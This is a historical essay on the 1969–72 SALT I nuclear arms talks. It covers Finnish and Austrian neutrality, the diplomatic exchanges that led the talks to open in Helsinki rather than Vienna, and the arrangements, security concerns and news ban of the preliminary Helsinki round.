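# Finland as host of the SALT I arms talks and the alternation between Helsinki and Vienna

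## The SALT I talks, the two superpowers and the two neutral hosts

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. The first series opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and ended at a summit in Moscow in May 1972. Until then, the delegations alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, the capitals of neutral Finland and neutral Austria. "SALT I" usually refers to both this series and the two agreements it produced. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors (later 100) for shooting down incoming missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Interim Agreement froze both countries' launchers for land-based and submarine-based missiles for five years, at roughly the number already built or under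 construction.

### Launchers, warheads and defences

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launches from a silo on land, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) from a tube in a submarine's hull. The silo or tube is the launcher. Launchers suited the negotiators because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, so a limit on launchers could be checked from outside.

The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967, when it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union kept building. By the signing in 1972, it had an estimated 1,618 ICBM launchers in service or under construction, while the United States still had 1,054, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Some Soviet missiles were also very large, and American planners worried that their payloads could destroy US missiles even in hardened silos.

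But counting launchers made the American position look worse than it was. The United States had more long-range bombers, and it was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile carry several warheads to separate targets. Under a freeze on launchers, a country could still triple the number of targets it threatened by replacing single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three.

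Defensive weapons also belonged in the talks, because a government that expects interceptors to stop some of its missiles has a reason to build more missiles. The Soviet Union had a limited ABM system around Moscow. The American programme, Safeguard, was far more ambitious on paper. It started with the protection of missile fields, but the plans included as many as twelve sites and covered populated areas and the government in Washington.

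Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, describe a dispute over whether to limit ABM systems separately from offensive weapons. Some American officials and outside experts wanted to limit ABM systems first, since strict limits would remove the pressure to build more offensive weapons. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on limiting both together. The Soviet missile force was growing, and their Safeguard ABM system was what they could trade for a halt to that growth. The Soviet government preferred an agreement on ABM systems alone, which would have left its missile programme untouched, and formally proposed one in December 1970. The delegations also disagreed on the more basic question of which weapons counted as "strategic".

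### Why talks, and why not until November 1969

Saving money was the two governments' clearest shared motive. Time's *Arms Control*, published in the autumn of 1969, described both countries as halfway through developing ABM systems and MIRVs, at a cost of billions, with each new weapon losing its value as the other side caught up. By then each country also had enough weapons to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own, so it was unclear what spending billions more would achieve.

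Garrity and Mahan argue that Nixon and Kissinger also treated arms control as part of a wider policy towards the Soviet Union. They wanted to steady the nuclear balance, and hoped that a set of agreements would give Soviet leaders a stake in peaceful relations and so discourage risky actions elsewhere. At home they faced growing opposition to the Vietnam War and a Congress whose support for Safeguard was doubtful, and an agreement would help with both. Soviet motives are harder to establish from American records. In the spring of 1971 Nixon supposed that the civilian leaders in Moscow wanted better relations because of economic difficulties and the quarrel with China, while the military resisted. This was an adversary's guess, made while he waited for an answer, but it was not implausible.

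The talks could have started more than a year earlier. Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, had raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when they met in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967. On 1 July 1968, at the signing of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Johnson announced that the two governments had agreed to begin. They had not yet announced a date or place when, as Russian Life (2007) recounts, Soviet forces began invading Czechoslovakia on 20 August. The political fallout ended Johnson's plan.

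On 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office, the Soviet Foreign Ministry declared itself willing to discuss strategic arms, but the talks did not begin for another ten months. *Time* blamed the Soviet side, reporting that the Nixon administration had confidently predicted an August start and then received little except hints and half-promises. American documents suggest the delay was less one-sided. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documentary volume on SALT describes nine months of preparation, with controversies over MIRVs and the SS-9, a heavy Soviet ICBM, and worries that the talks might conflict with the ABM programme. The administration did not set up its Verification Panel, which studied whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance, until July 1969. In October the Soviet ambassador finally gave Nixon a date and city for the talks, 17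 November in Helsinki.

### The people

Nixon and Kissinger, his assistant for national security affairs, kept the American side of SALT under close control. William Rogers, the secretary of state, publicly called the talks possibly the most important in which the government would take part, but he had much less influence on them than his office would suggest. The chief American negotiator was Gerard Smith, a 55-year-old lawyer who had advised the Eisenhower administration on atomic and disarmament policy and now directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Smith had suggested the "hot line" between Washington and Moscow in 1960. His Soviet counterpart was Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister.

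Smith and Semenov led the official delegations in Helsinki and Vienna, which historians call the front channel. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, met Kissinger privately in a back channel. In early 1971, Nixon and Kissinger were hiding even the existence of this back channel from Rogers and Smith.

The three most important Finns were Urho Kekkonen, who had been president since 1956 and dominated foreign policy, Ahti Karjalainen, the foreign minister, and Max Jakobson, the ambassador to the United Nations. Jakobson had published a book in English, *Finnish Neutrality*, in 1968. Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi (2016), in *Neutrality as Identity?*, cite it as a good example of how Finnish diplomats worked throughout the Cold War to interpret the country's treaty with the Soviet Union in a way that left room for credible neutrality.

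### Finnish neutrality: a policy beside a treaty

That treaty came out of Finland's position in 1948. Finland had fought the Soviet Union twice during the Second World War, the second time alongside Germany, and had lost territory. The two countries shared a border of some 1,300 kilometres. On 22 February 1948 Joseph Stalin wrote to the Finnish president, J. K. Paasikivi, proposing a pact like those he had just made with Hungary and Romania. Paasikivi stalled, and the delay helped Finland. In *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948*, on jkpaasikivi.fi, the historian Kimmo Rentola attributes the outcome to how quickly the international situation worsened for Stalin that March, when Western states answered the communist coup in Prague with a defence pact. The Soviet foreign minister let the negotiators, who included Kekkonen, work from a Finnish draft.

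Finland and the Soviet Union signed the Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance on 6 April. If Germany or a state allied with it attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland, the Finns undertook to fight back, but only on their own territory, if necessary with Soviet assistance or jointly with Soviet forces. Soviet help was not automatic, since the two governments would have to consult first. The preamble acknowledged Finland's wish to stay outside great-power conflicts. Finnish governments based their neutrality on that clause, but it bound the Soviet Union to very little. Jašić (2024), in *Finland's Cold War Neutrality*, considers its legal force as neutrality minimal.

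Consultation was the weak point. Finnish officials held that its purpose would be to judge whether a threat existed and whether the country needed help. Jašić writes that the strictest Soviet interpreters thought the two sides would meet only to settle what kind of military aid to provide. On 30 October 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government sent a note proposing military consultations against a supposed West German threat in the Baltic. Kekkonen went to see Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and persuaded him to drop the idea. In return, Finland promised to keep a close watch on security developments in northern Europe. After that, Finnish governments had a strong reason to keep tension in Europe low, because the Soviet Union would then have no occasion to propose consultations again. They also took care to anticipate Soviet objections, a habit that critics abroad came to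 call "Finlandization".

Finland therefore had to prove its neutrality through its conduct. It kept trade missions in both German states and recognised neither. In the UN General Assembly it abstained on the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Möttölä (2021), in *From Aspiration to Consummation and Transition*, describes Finland as pursuing neutrality without anchoring its status in international law, which gave it flexibility. It also made Finland's status depend heavily on whether other governments, above all the Soviet one, were willing to call it neutral.

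By 1969 that willingness was in question. Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi date the change to the invasion of Czechoslovakia, after which Soviet leaders withdrew their acknowledgement of Finnish neutrality just as the United States and other Western countries became eager to praise it. In Möttölä's account, joint communiqués referred to Finland's established policy of neutrality until 1970, and in 1971 the Soviet side pushed through a formula in which Finland merely *aspired* to such a policy. The two accounts are consistent if the dispute began among officials and reached the communiqués later. Either way, the dispute continued during the years when Finland hosted SALT.

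### Austrian neutrality: a constitutional law

Unlike Finland, Austria had a legal text that established its neutrality. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France occupied Austria after the war. In April 1955 an Austrian delegation signed a memorandum in Moscow that committed the country to permanent neutrality on the Swiss model, according to Austria-Forum's *Neutralität*. The State Treaty of 15 May ended the occupation and restored Austria's sovereignty. On 26 October the Austrian parliament passed a constitutional law on neutrality. International Constitutional Law's *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955) gives the text in English. In two short paragraphs, Austria declares its permanent neutrality "of her own free will", undertakes to defend it with all the means at its disposal, and permanently rules out military alliances and foreign bases. The phrase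 "free will" is a slight overstatement, since Austria had signed the Moscow memorandum six months earlier. But the obligation was now Austria's own law, applied equally to every state, and did not provide for military consultations with a neighbour.

Soviet leaders valued Austrian neutrality because they feared Germany, a fear also reflected in the Finnish treaty. According to Demokratiezentrum Wien (2022), they saw Austrian neutrality primarily as a guarantee against a revival of West German "imperialism", and also as a warning signal, since its collapse in peacetime, like that of Austria's independence in 1938, would probably mean that an attack on the Eastern bloc was coming.

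Austria's legal status did not prevent disputes over its neutrality. Graf-Steiner and Ruggenthaler (2024), in *Österreich als Vermittler im Kalten Krieg?*, recount how the Soviet government accused Austria of breaching its neutrality in 1956 by letting relief flights for Hungary use Vienna's airport. In July 1958 the United States flew troops from West Germany to the Middle East through Austrian airspace without asking. The Soviet government then offered to defend Austria, by force if need be, and the Austrians replied that under the State Treaty the defence of their neutrality was a matter for all four powers. Finland could not have given that answer, because the only other party to its treaty was the Soviet Union, the country it had most reason to fear. When the Soviet government cast doubt on both countries' neutrality after August 1968, Austria could point to its constitution and the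 four powers that had signed the State Treaty, while Finland had its record and Kekkonen's standing in Moscow.

### Good offices and mediation

Diplomats distinguish two ways a third state can help a negotiation. A state offering *good offices* brings the parties together, by carrying messages or providing a place to meet, but takes no part in the substance. A state offering *mediation* proposes what the parties should agree on. Writers on neutrality often confuse the two because neutral governments liked to claim both. Kekkonen once said that Finland should be a doctor rather than a judge in world affairs, which leaves open how far it should go in proposing terms.

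Austria tried both mediation and good offices over Berlin within three years. After Khrushchev set off a crisis over the city in 1958, Chancellor Julius Raab and Bruno Kreisky, foreign minister from 1959, offered Austria as a mediator for the first time in the Cold War, but their efforts failed. According to Graf-Steiner and Ruggenthaler, Khrushchev saw the Austrians less as mediators than as mouthpieces for his own aims. Austria's good offices were more welcome. In June 1961 it hosted a summit in Vienna between Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy but took no part in the talks. The two leaders settled nothing about Berlin, and the Wall went up a few weeks later.

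## How Helsinki was chosen in 1969

American and Soviet officials began discussing a site for SALT in May 1969, starting with Geneva, although Vienna had already hosted one superpower summit. On 8 May Rogers told Dobrynin he understood that someone had informally suggested Geneva, and he assumed the Soviet side would have no problem with it. Dobrynin replied that Geneva might be acceptable, but that setting an opening date mattered more than the place. The American note of their talk is in *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*, a chapter of the State Department's published documents on relations with the Soviet Union.

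Dobrynin left the initiative to the Americans because Soviet leaders had instructed him more than a month before not to bring up the talks with anyone himself. They resented speculation in the American press that economic pressure was making them eager for talks, as he had told Llewellyn Thompson, a former US ambassador in Moscow, at dinner three days earlier. In a letter to Nixon a few weeks later, Kosygin likewise said that he awaited American views on when the talks should start. The Americans therefore had to propose a date and a city, and the Soviet government could choose from their proposals.

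### Vienna or Helsinki, June 1969

Rogers raised Helsinki as a possible site on 11 June, when Dobrynin called on him before leaving for consultations in Moscow. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes the report that Rogers sent Nixon that evening, the only known American account of this part of the conversation. Rogers proposed beginning on 30 or 31 July and told Dobrynin that the United States was flexible about the site. He said that Geneva was perhaps not the most desirable place because of the other activities there, and that the two governments might consider alternatives, "possibly Vienna or Helsinki". He also suggested that an American team could go to Moscow, or a Soviet team to Washington, for a couple of weeks of preliminary talks, after which the governments would choose a permanent site. Dobrynin said he would report this as soon as he got home.

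Rogers does not seem to have attached much weight to his mention of Helsinki. It was the second of two examples, introduced with "possibly", and he gave it before his chief negotiator, Smith, had advised him on sites. Nine days later, on 20 June, Smith sent him a paper on the advantages and disadvantages of the possible sites, with a covering note saying that he had been looking for one that would reduce the "circus" aspects of SALT. Smith's order of preference was Washington and Moscow, then Vienna, then Geneva, then Helsinki.

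So Rogers had steered Dobrynin away from a city that Smith thought tolerable and towards the one Smith liked least. The two men were closer on using Washington and Moscow, which Rogers had suggested for a preliminary phase and Smith ranked first for the talks as a whole. The delegations would presumably have drawn smaller crowds in a closed government building in either capital than in a neutral city where their arrival was a major event. But nobody seems to have pursued the idea once the discussion had turned to Vienna and Helsinki.

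Smith wrote in his memoir, *Doubletalk*, that he opposed Helsinki because it lay "almost at Leningrad's back door", it was unfit for negotiating in winter, and many Soviet agents were known to operate in Finland. As the summer passed without a date, he pestered Rogers and the White House, and he had security officials explain the danger that the agents posed to his delegation.

The complaint about winter was fair, but it would have mattered little when Rogers first mentioned Helsinki. He was then proposing to open the talks at the end of July, and a short first phase would have ended before the cold set in. Winter became a serious objection only because the Soviets took four months to reply. The argument about spies is harder to judge. Finland's position next to the Soviet Union certainly made Soviet intelligence work easier there, but Vienna, the neutral site Smith preferred, was also a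 notorious centre of espionage. Smith's stronger point was probably about bargaining. He wrote that it would be hard to move the talks once they had settled in Helsinki, and he disliked "losing this first trick in the SALT game".

### What Rogers told the Finns and the Austrians

The Soviets had still not answered by September, when Rogers discussed the site with both possible hosts. On 12 September the Finnish ambassador gave a dinner for Rogers and Karjalainen, and the two ministers talked informally afterwards. Rogers said the Americans were thinking of proposing Helsinki as one possible site for SALT, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland*. He evidently did not mention that he had already suggested it to Dobrynin three months earlier.

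Karjalainen answered that Finland hoped the talks would succeed and would be pleased if they were held in Helsinki, provided that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted this. Finland's claim to neutrality depended on its conduct, and this condition let it avoid the risks of campaigning for the talks. If the Americans had resisted such a campaign, Finland would have looked like it was pressing a Soviet preference on them. If the Soviet leaders had resisted, Finland would have annoyed the neighbour it most needed to avoid annoying. Karjalainen also told Rogers that Finland was willing to help in any way it could. Rogers, in turn, called Finland a neutral in the best sense and said the Swedish kind of neutrality was harder to understand.

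Ten days later, however, in New York for the UN General Assembly, Rogers told the Austrian foreign minister, Kurt Waldheim, that he would push for Vienna if the Soviet response on SALT was favourable. Waldheim said it was important for his government to get Soviet agreement to Vienna because of what this would mean for the city as an international meeting place. The Austrians had already raised the matter with the Soviet side but had received no response. Rogers's telegram about the meeting is in the State Department's documentary chapter *Austria*.

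Waldheim had also discussed the site with Karjalainen, and reported that the Finns "were not campaigning" for Helsinki. He told Rogers why he feared Vienna might still lose, and his reasons are among the few contemporary guesses at Soviet motives. If the Soviet side insisted on Helsinki, he was willing to accept a compromise that the Americans could propose "for climatic reasons", with six months in Vienna and six in Helsinki. Rogers added that the Americans wanted to check the condition of their embassy building in Helsinki.

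Rogers may simply have been polite to each minister in turn, but American policy may also have hardened in the meantime. Nixon later said that Rogers had been instructed to point out the difficulties of Helsinki, and Smith had been lobbying against the city for weeks. The talk of a fallback suggests that by 22 September the Americans already expected the Soviets to prefer Helsinki, although the Soviet government had not formally stated a preference. That would fit Smith's recollection that the Soviets "naturally pounced" on the idea while the date was still open. "Pounced" would otherwise be an odd word, because the Soviet reply did not come until October.

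Rogers met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on the evening of 22 September and twice more before the end of the month. At the first meeting, Gromyko hinted that his government might soon propose "preliminary" talks. Kissinger wrote in a memorandum to Nixon, printed in *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*, that he could not tell whether this caution came from difficulties in reaching decisions in Moscow or from a belief that the Americans were more eager. On 27 September he told Dobrynin that the Americans had hoped for a reply on SALT by then, and Dobrynin said there would be one in due course. Afterwards Kissinger advised Nixon that the United States should not plead for the talks.

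### Dobrynin's answer

The reply bypassed Rogers. On 17 October Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger to arrange a meeting with Nixon and mentioned that he had not gone through the State Department. Kissinger said he would keep it that way. Three days later, in the Oval Office, Dobrynin handed Nixon a short announcement proposing that SALT open in Helsinki on 17 November.

Nixon, who preferred Vienna, asked Dobrynin why the talks should be in Helsinki. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dobrynin replied that the site did not matter much to the Soviet Union, but that Secretary of State Rogers had proposed Helsinki in June as one possibility and the Soviet government had decided to accept it. Nixon objected that Rogers had been instructed to point out the difficulties with Helsinki. Dobrynin answered that all Rogers had said to Gromyko was "to hell with 'Sinki",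 which was not a diplomatic suggestion. He added that if the Americans preferred another place, this should not be too difficult.

Kissinger then asked what the Soviet side meant by calling the discussions preliminary. Dobrynin said that the word referred only to the first phase and had no particular significance. He suggested that the talks could begin in Helsinki and then move to Vienna. Kissinger said that the Americans had to consult some allies, but he saw no insuperable difficulties.

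This was the meeting's only discussion of the site, and it was brief. Dobrynin next read aloud a Soviet aide-mémoire, included in the longer version of the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which listed complaints about American policy in Europe, the Middle East and Vietnam but did not mention Helsinki. When he had finished, Nixon gave him a yellow pad, told him to take notes and spoke almost without interruption for half an hour, chiefly about Vietnam. Kissinger had also given Vietnam priority in his talking points for the meeting. Under these, Nixon's basic purpose was to keep Soviet leaders worried about what he might do in Vietnam around 1 November, and he was to make clear that SALT would not by itself repair relations.

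Nixon could probably have had Vienna that day if he had insisted, since he had stated his preference and Dobrynin had all but invited him to act on it. But on 25 October, according to The American Presidency Project, the White House announced that the talks would open in Helsinki on 17 November. Smith's memoir gives part of the reason. Secretary of State Rogers held that the Americans had offered the Soviets a choice, and that the Soviets' acceptance of one option "amounted to a contract". The Americans had first proposed to start in July, so a wish to avoid further delay may also have contributed, as may Kissinger's dislike of asking for favours over SALT. Nixon and his chief negotiator both disliked Helsinki, but the American government accepted it, mainly because Rogers had mentioned it to the Soviets.

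Smith did win one concession from the White House, which agreed not to accept Helsinki for the later phases of the negotiation, though it afterwards had to soften this position. By then both governments had thought of using two cities. In September Rogers had discussed with Waldheim dividing the year between Vienna and Helsinki, and in October Dobrynin had suggested moving from one city to the other. The Soviet suggestion had no timetable, though, and left open whether the delegations would ever return to Helsinki.

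### Whether Finland offered to host SALT

Rogers, for the United States, suggested Helsinki to Dobrynin in June 1969 and to Karjalainen in September. Karjalainen consented in advance, on a condition. The exchanges of that year give little support to the common claim that Finland "offered" to host the talks. If either neutral government put itself forward in 1969, it was Austria's, which had approached the Soviet side about Vienna without success.

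Finland's well-known offer that spring concerned a conference on European security, not the arms talks. On 5 May 1969 its government sent a memorandum about the conference to every European state, the United States and Canada. Halmesvirta (2025) writes in *The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE, 1975)* that Finland offered to take charge of the preliminary consultations between governments, and to host the conference itself if the others thought it appropriate. The conference eventually met as the CSCE, and its leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975.

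Governments that received the memorandum treated it as an offer about the security conference. Hansard (1969) records that on 25 July the British MP Frank Allaun asked in the House of Commons how the government had responded to Finland's offer to host a conference on European security. The minister, William Whitlock, replied that Britain welcomed the spirit of the offer, had noted it and would bear it in mind. In September Karjalainen also described the May initiative to Rogers as a suggestion to hold bilateral discussions, leading to a preliminary conference and then a full one in Helsinki. He discussed SALT separately, and his only recorded statement about hosting it was the conditional one.

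The only evidence on the other side is a remark by Halmesvirta, who writes that Jakobson "had prepared the proposal to host both the security conference and the salt talks". The claim is plausible, because Jakobson hoped to become the next UN secretary-general. He needed the support of both superpowers, and a SALT session in Helsinki would have helped his candidacy. But Halmesvirta doesn't date the SALT proposal, say who received it, or cite a source for it. "Prepared" also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone sent it.

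The remark could have several explanations. Jakobson may have drafted a proposal that stayed in the Foreign Ministry, or sounded out American and Soviet colleagues in New York without putting anything on paper. Two events may also have been confused in retrospect, since Finland offered to host one set of talks in May and hosted another in November. Waldheim's report that the Finns were not campaigning is only modest evidence against an active offer, because he was repeating what Karjalainen, speaking to a rival, had told him.

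Neither the American records of these exchanges nor Halmesvirta's article contains a separate Finnish offer to host SALT, with a date and a recipient. If one exists, the obvious places to look are the Finnish Foreign Ministry's archive, Jakobson's memoirs and Kekkonen's diaries, which the historian Juhani Suomi edited. On present evidence, it is safer to say that Finland offered to host the security conference and agreed to host SALT.

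Rogers may have listed Helsinki because of a Finnish memorandum. The US government had received it five weeks before he named the city to Dobrynin, and in it Finland presented itself as a place for East–West negotiation. But Rogers gave no reason for including Helsinki, and he might have thought of any neutral capital with an American and a Soviet embassy.

### Why the Soviet government took Helsinki

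Dobrynin said that Rogers had proposed Helsinki and the Soviet leaders had gone along with it. An ambassador's account of his government's motives, given to the other side, deserves some caution, but Rogers's report of 11 June confirms that he had named the city. The explanation is incomplete, however. Rogers had named two cities, with Vienna first, and by October the Soviet government knew that the Americans disliked Helsinki. If it had only wanted to be agreeable, it would have chosen Vienna, so it must have had some other reason to prefer Helsinki, even if only slightly.

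Smith thought it obvious that Helsinki appealed to the Soviets because it was near Leningrad, some 300 kilometres away. A Soviet delegation there would be close to home, within easy reach of couriers and advisers, in a country that Soviet intelligence knew well. These were real advantages, but they would have applied in any year, and the Soviets did not act as though they were worth pressing hard for. In May Dobrynin had thought Geneva might do, and in October he proposed Helsinki and volunteered Vienna for the next phase in the same conversation. Smith had also lost the argument by the time he wrote his account, and a story in which the Soviets seized on a convenient city made Rogers's slip look more serious.

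Waldheim told Rogers that Austria had recently incurred some Soviet ill-feeling for two reasons. Sudeten Germans, whom Czechoslovakia had expelled after the war, had held a meeting in Vienna, and the Austrian press and broadcasters had harshly criticised the Soviet Union on the first anniversary of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. This ill-feeling would explain the Soviet silence when the Austrians asked about Vienna, but it fits less well with Dobrynin's suggestion, four weeks later, that the talks should move there. At most, it prevented Vienna from hosting the opening session, and Waldheim was only guessing at the reason for the silence.

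He also thought that Soviet leaders might feel they owed the Finns something for offering to host the security conference in Helsinki. They had good reason to be grateful because, as Bürgisser and Zala explain in *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had long wanted such a conference to confirm the borders and political order that the war had left in Europe. They renewed their call for one from Budapest on 17 March 1969. It came only months after the invasion of Czechoslovakia and met with scepticism in the West. French diplomats suspected that one aim was to get Western governments to put the invasion behind them.

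A neutral sponsor was useful to the Soviet leaders in these circumstances. Karjalainen assured Rogers that the initiative had been entirely Finland's own, but this was only partly true. Halmesvirta writes that the Soviets had pressed Finland for weeks, and that Kekkonen then had his advisers draft a different proposal, which included the United States and Canada. Later in September Kekkonen told the Hungarian leader János Kádár that he had needed to turn the Warsaw Pact's call into something NATO countries could accept. The Soviet Union thus got its conference back on the agenda in a form that Western governments found harder to dismiss. Holding SALT in Helsinki would help the plan by showing that the Americans were willing to do serious business there.

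In Halmesvirta's judgement, the decision to hold the first round in Helsinki lent moral support to the choice of the city for the European security conference. This does not prove that Soviet leaders proposed Helsinki for that reason. Rogers had already told Karjalainen on 12 September that the city would be an acceptable site if a conference took place. The Americans doubted Soviet intentions in calling one, and holding SALT in the same city would do little to remove those doubts. On 20 October, the day they proposed Helsinki, Soviet leaders did urge the United States in an aide-mémoire to help settle the situation that the war had left in Europe. The subject was therefore on their minds, but they did not link it to the site.

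Support for Finland's plan is probably the better of the two political explanations, because it gives a reason to prefer Helsinki in particular and is compatible with moving to Vienna afterwards. The city's nearness to Leningrad fits equally well, and only Soviet records of the decision could show which of the two explains the choice. The American documents do show that the preference was weak, whatever its source. Soviet leaders chose Helsinki over Vienna when Rogers had made both available, but did not insist on it when Nixon asked why.

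## The preliminary round in Helsinki, November–December 1969

The first SALT session lasted five weeks, from 17 November to 22 December 1969, and few people expected it to limit any weapons. The two governments had announced only a "preliminary discussion of the questions involved". *Limiting Strategic Arms* (1969), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, predicted about a month of talks to produce subjects for a fuller negotiation later. TIME's *What Can SALT Halt* also forecast a short round, spent mostly on an agenda.

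The delegations began with a ceremony in the Finnish state banquet hall, an ornate building known in Helsinki as Smolna. Russian governors-general had lived there when Finland belonged to the Russian Empire. The nickname dates from the Finnish civil war of 1918, when the Red Guards made the building their headquarters, as the Bolsheviks had done with Smolny in Petrograd. Janos Gereben, a Honolulu newspaperman living in Vienna on a fellowship, described the hosts' arrangements in some detail in *Salt and Pepper* (1969), a sardonic letter from Helsinki. He wrote that the Finns told the diplomats at the ceremony that "now we will leave you alone so you can do your work".

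The Finns provided the ceremony and looked after the journalists. The two delegations found their own meeting rooms, offices and communications, and agreed between themselves on the rules of the talks.

### The press centre at the Hotel Marski

Finland's most visible contribution was a press centre in the Hotel Marski, in the middle of the city. Hostesses met the journalists at the airport, and about 300 journalists worked in the hotel's banquet hall. Two floors below, Gereben found a communications room with 40 telephones and 40 new Siemens teletypes, which sent typed text over a telegraph line. There was one of each for every seven or eight journalists. Twelve operators ran the teletypes and six ran the switchboard. TIME's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* (1969) puts the number of foreign correspondents at 220, which fits the figure of 300 if Gereben also counted Finns.

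The printed matter was in English and Russian. Gereben first noticed this on a flyer at the airport desk, which advertised a lunch buffet and a nightclub's naked dancer, with English on one side and Russian on the other. He joked that this proved Finnish neutrality, but treating the two languages alike was an easy and visible way for the hosts to avoid favouring either side.

The press centre had almost no news, so its staff tried to keep the journalists occupied. They piped Voice of America broadcasts into the hall and set up three televisions for that week's Apollo 12 moon landing. Some correspondents interviewed the multilingual students who worked there, and others interviewed each other. Finnair sold the journalists half-price domestic flights and offered special tours, including one to Leningrad. There was also an icebreaker cruise, although the sea had not yet frozen. Together, the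 Finns and the two embassies gave two receptions a day, but the journalists soon found that they met only other journalists there.

Neither Gereben nor TIME says what all this cost or who paid. Finland probably paid for much of the press centre, since Finns organised and staffed it, though the correspondents may have paid for their own calls and telegrams. The working meetings would have cost the Finnish state little, because it did not provide the rooms.

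### Two embassies and a coin

The delegations alternated between the American and Soviet embassies. TIME reported that they tossed an American quarter to decide who would speak first. The Soviets called tails and won. The Americans hosted the first working session, and the Soviets hosted the second two days later. With this arrangement, neither delegation had to rely on a room prepared by a third government or always negotiate on the other's premises.

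The American embassy had no room large enough for a conference table, so workmen removed a glass partition between two offices. Even then, the space barely held the negotiators and interpreters. The Americans had wanted to check the building's condition in September, and the need to remove the partition suggests that they had reason to. The 26 members of the American delegation had temporary offices in the US consulate.

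The two ambassadors also sent joint invitations, in Russian and English, to a reception at the Kaivohuone, a Helsinki restaurant better known for rock music. Smith and Semenov exchanged good wishes over champagne, and the other delegates ate smoked reindeer. Finland's leaders, usually the hosts, were among the two embassies' guests. TIME considered the joint invitation a unique act of diplomatic cordiality.

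### Telegrams and Soviet agents

Smith had to clear his statements with Washington during this round, so he needed secure communications, which ran through the American embassy. The State Department and the White House both telegraphed instructions to him there. On 4 December Kissinger cabled him that Nixon had appreciated his second letter, dated 24 November, and looked forward to further reports "in this channel" (*Cable to Gerard Smith from Henry Kissinger*, 1969). Smith was therefore writing to the president through the White House while also receiving instructions from the State Department. Neither government would have sent secret messages over the Finnish teletypes at the Marski, which were for the press.

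Soviet espionage had been one of Smith's objections to Helsinki before the talks, and his delegation soon had an incident to deal with. On 19 November, two days after the opening, CIA director Richard Helms sent Kissinger a memorandum about it. The papers are in Kissinger's *CIA Report on Soviet Intelligence Activities at Talks in Helsinki* (1969), but government censors have blacked out the description of the incident. The legible text describes the precautions Smith took. He called together the whole American delegation and its staff and warned them again about the hazards of working in Helsinki. He also set up a system for reporting every local contact with the Soviets to the State Department's regional security officer.

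Helms offered several explanations of the Soviet motive. One that the censors left in was that the Soviets hoped to provoke an official American protest, which they could then present as evidence that the United States was trying to sabotage the talks. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who handled Soviet affairs on Kissinger's staff, found the CIA's interpretation a bit far-fetched. He was not surprised that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, would try something to see how much it could get away with. He wrote on 28 November that the Americans should consider active countermeasures if it tried again. In the calmer memorandum he had prepared for Kissinger to send Nixon, he wrote that there had been no further reports of similar incidents and that Smith's precautions were enough.

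The incident shows that Smith's warnings about Soviet agents had some basis, but it is weaker evidence against Helsinki as a site. The draft for Nixon attributed the Soviet interest to the "unusual qualifications" of the American representatives, several of whom knew a great deal about nuclear weapons and intelligence. The KGB would have been just as interested in them in Vienna. TIME reported that American security officers also worried that Soviet agents might have installed listening devices in three apartment buildings within 100 yards of the consulate, but it did not report that anyone had found one.

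The legible parts of the American memoranda cover only the Americans' own security measures, not how the Finnish police protected the delegations or whether the Finnish security police watched the Soviet agents.

### Were Helsinki's facilities good enough?

By early December American officials were arguing in public that the talks should move elsewhere after the exploratory phase. Gereben quoted the State Department as saying that Helsinki was too small and lacked Vienna's facilities. He thought the first complaint irrelevant and the second untrue. The Finns, he wrote, had taken the trouble to produce a communications centre that the Austrians "couldn't dream of". Although he had complained at length about the darkness, the opera and the nightlife, he considered the lack of diversion an advantage, and thought Lapland would be better still. Delegates in Helsinki had little to do except work,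 he argued, whereas those at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 had danced their way through it.

Gereben lived in Vienna and had seen the Marski in operation, so his comparison carries some weight. But he was impressed by the service for journalists, which mattered least to the negotiators because they had agreed not to talk to the press. He was also unreliable on the politics. He wrote that Vienna was "really out" from Moscow's point of view, but the main talks opened there four months later.

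The State Department could have cited its cramped meeting room and borrowed offices, but these were shortcomings of American property in Helsinki. A larger Finnish building would have helped only if both delegations had trusted it enough to negotiate there. TIME called the Finns excellent hosts in the same sentence in which it reported that the Americans were unhappy about security. Complaining about facilities may have been a more polite way to make the case, since American diplomats could hardly tell the Finns in public that their capital was full of Soviet agents.

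### A ban on news

At their first meeting Smith and Semenov agreed to keep the proceedings classified and to give no press briefings. According to TIME, the Soviets had proposed the ban, and it covered both announcements and background briefings, in which officials give reporters information they may use without naming the source. Semenov told reporters at the Kaivohuone that this was "a time to be silent with the press".

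According to *SALT 1*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the talks were kept secret to encourage a free and frank exchange. An official who expects his remarks to appear in the newspaper has to speak partly to his own public and allies, and he finds it harder to drop a position once people at home have read about it. The bored correspondents at the Marski knew, Gereben wrote, that once one delegation began to leak, the talks would turn into yet another exchange of propaganda.

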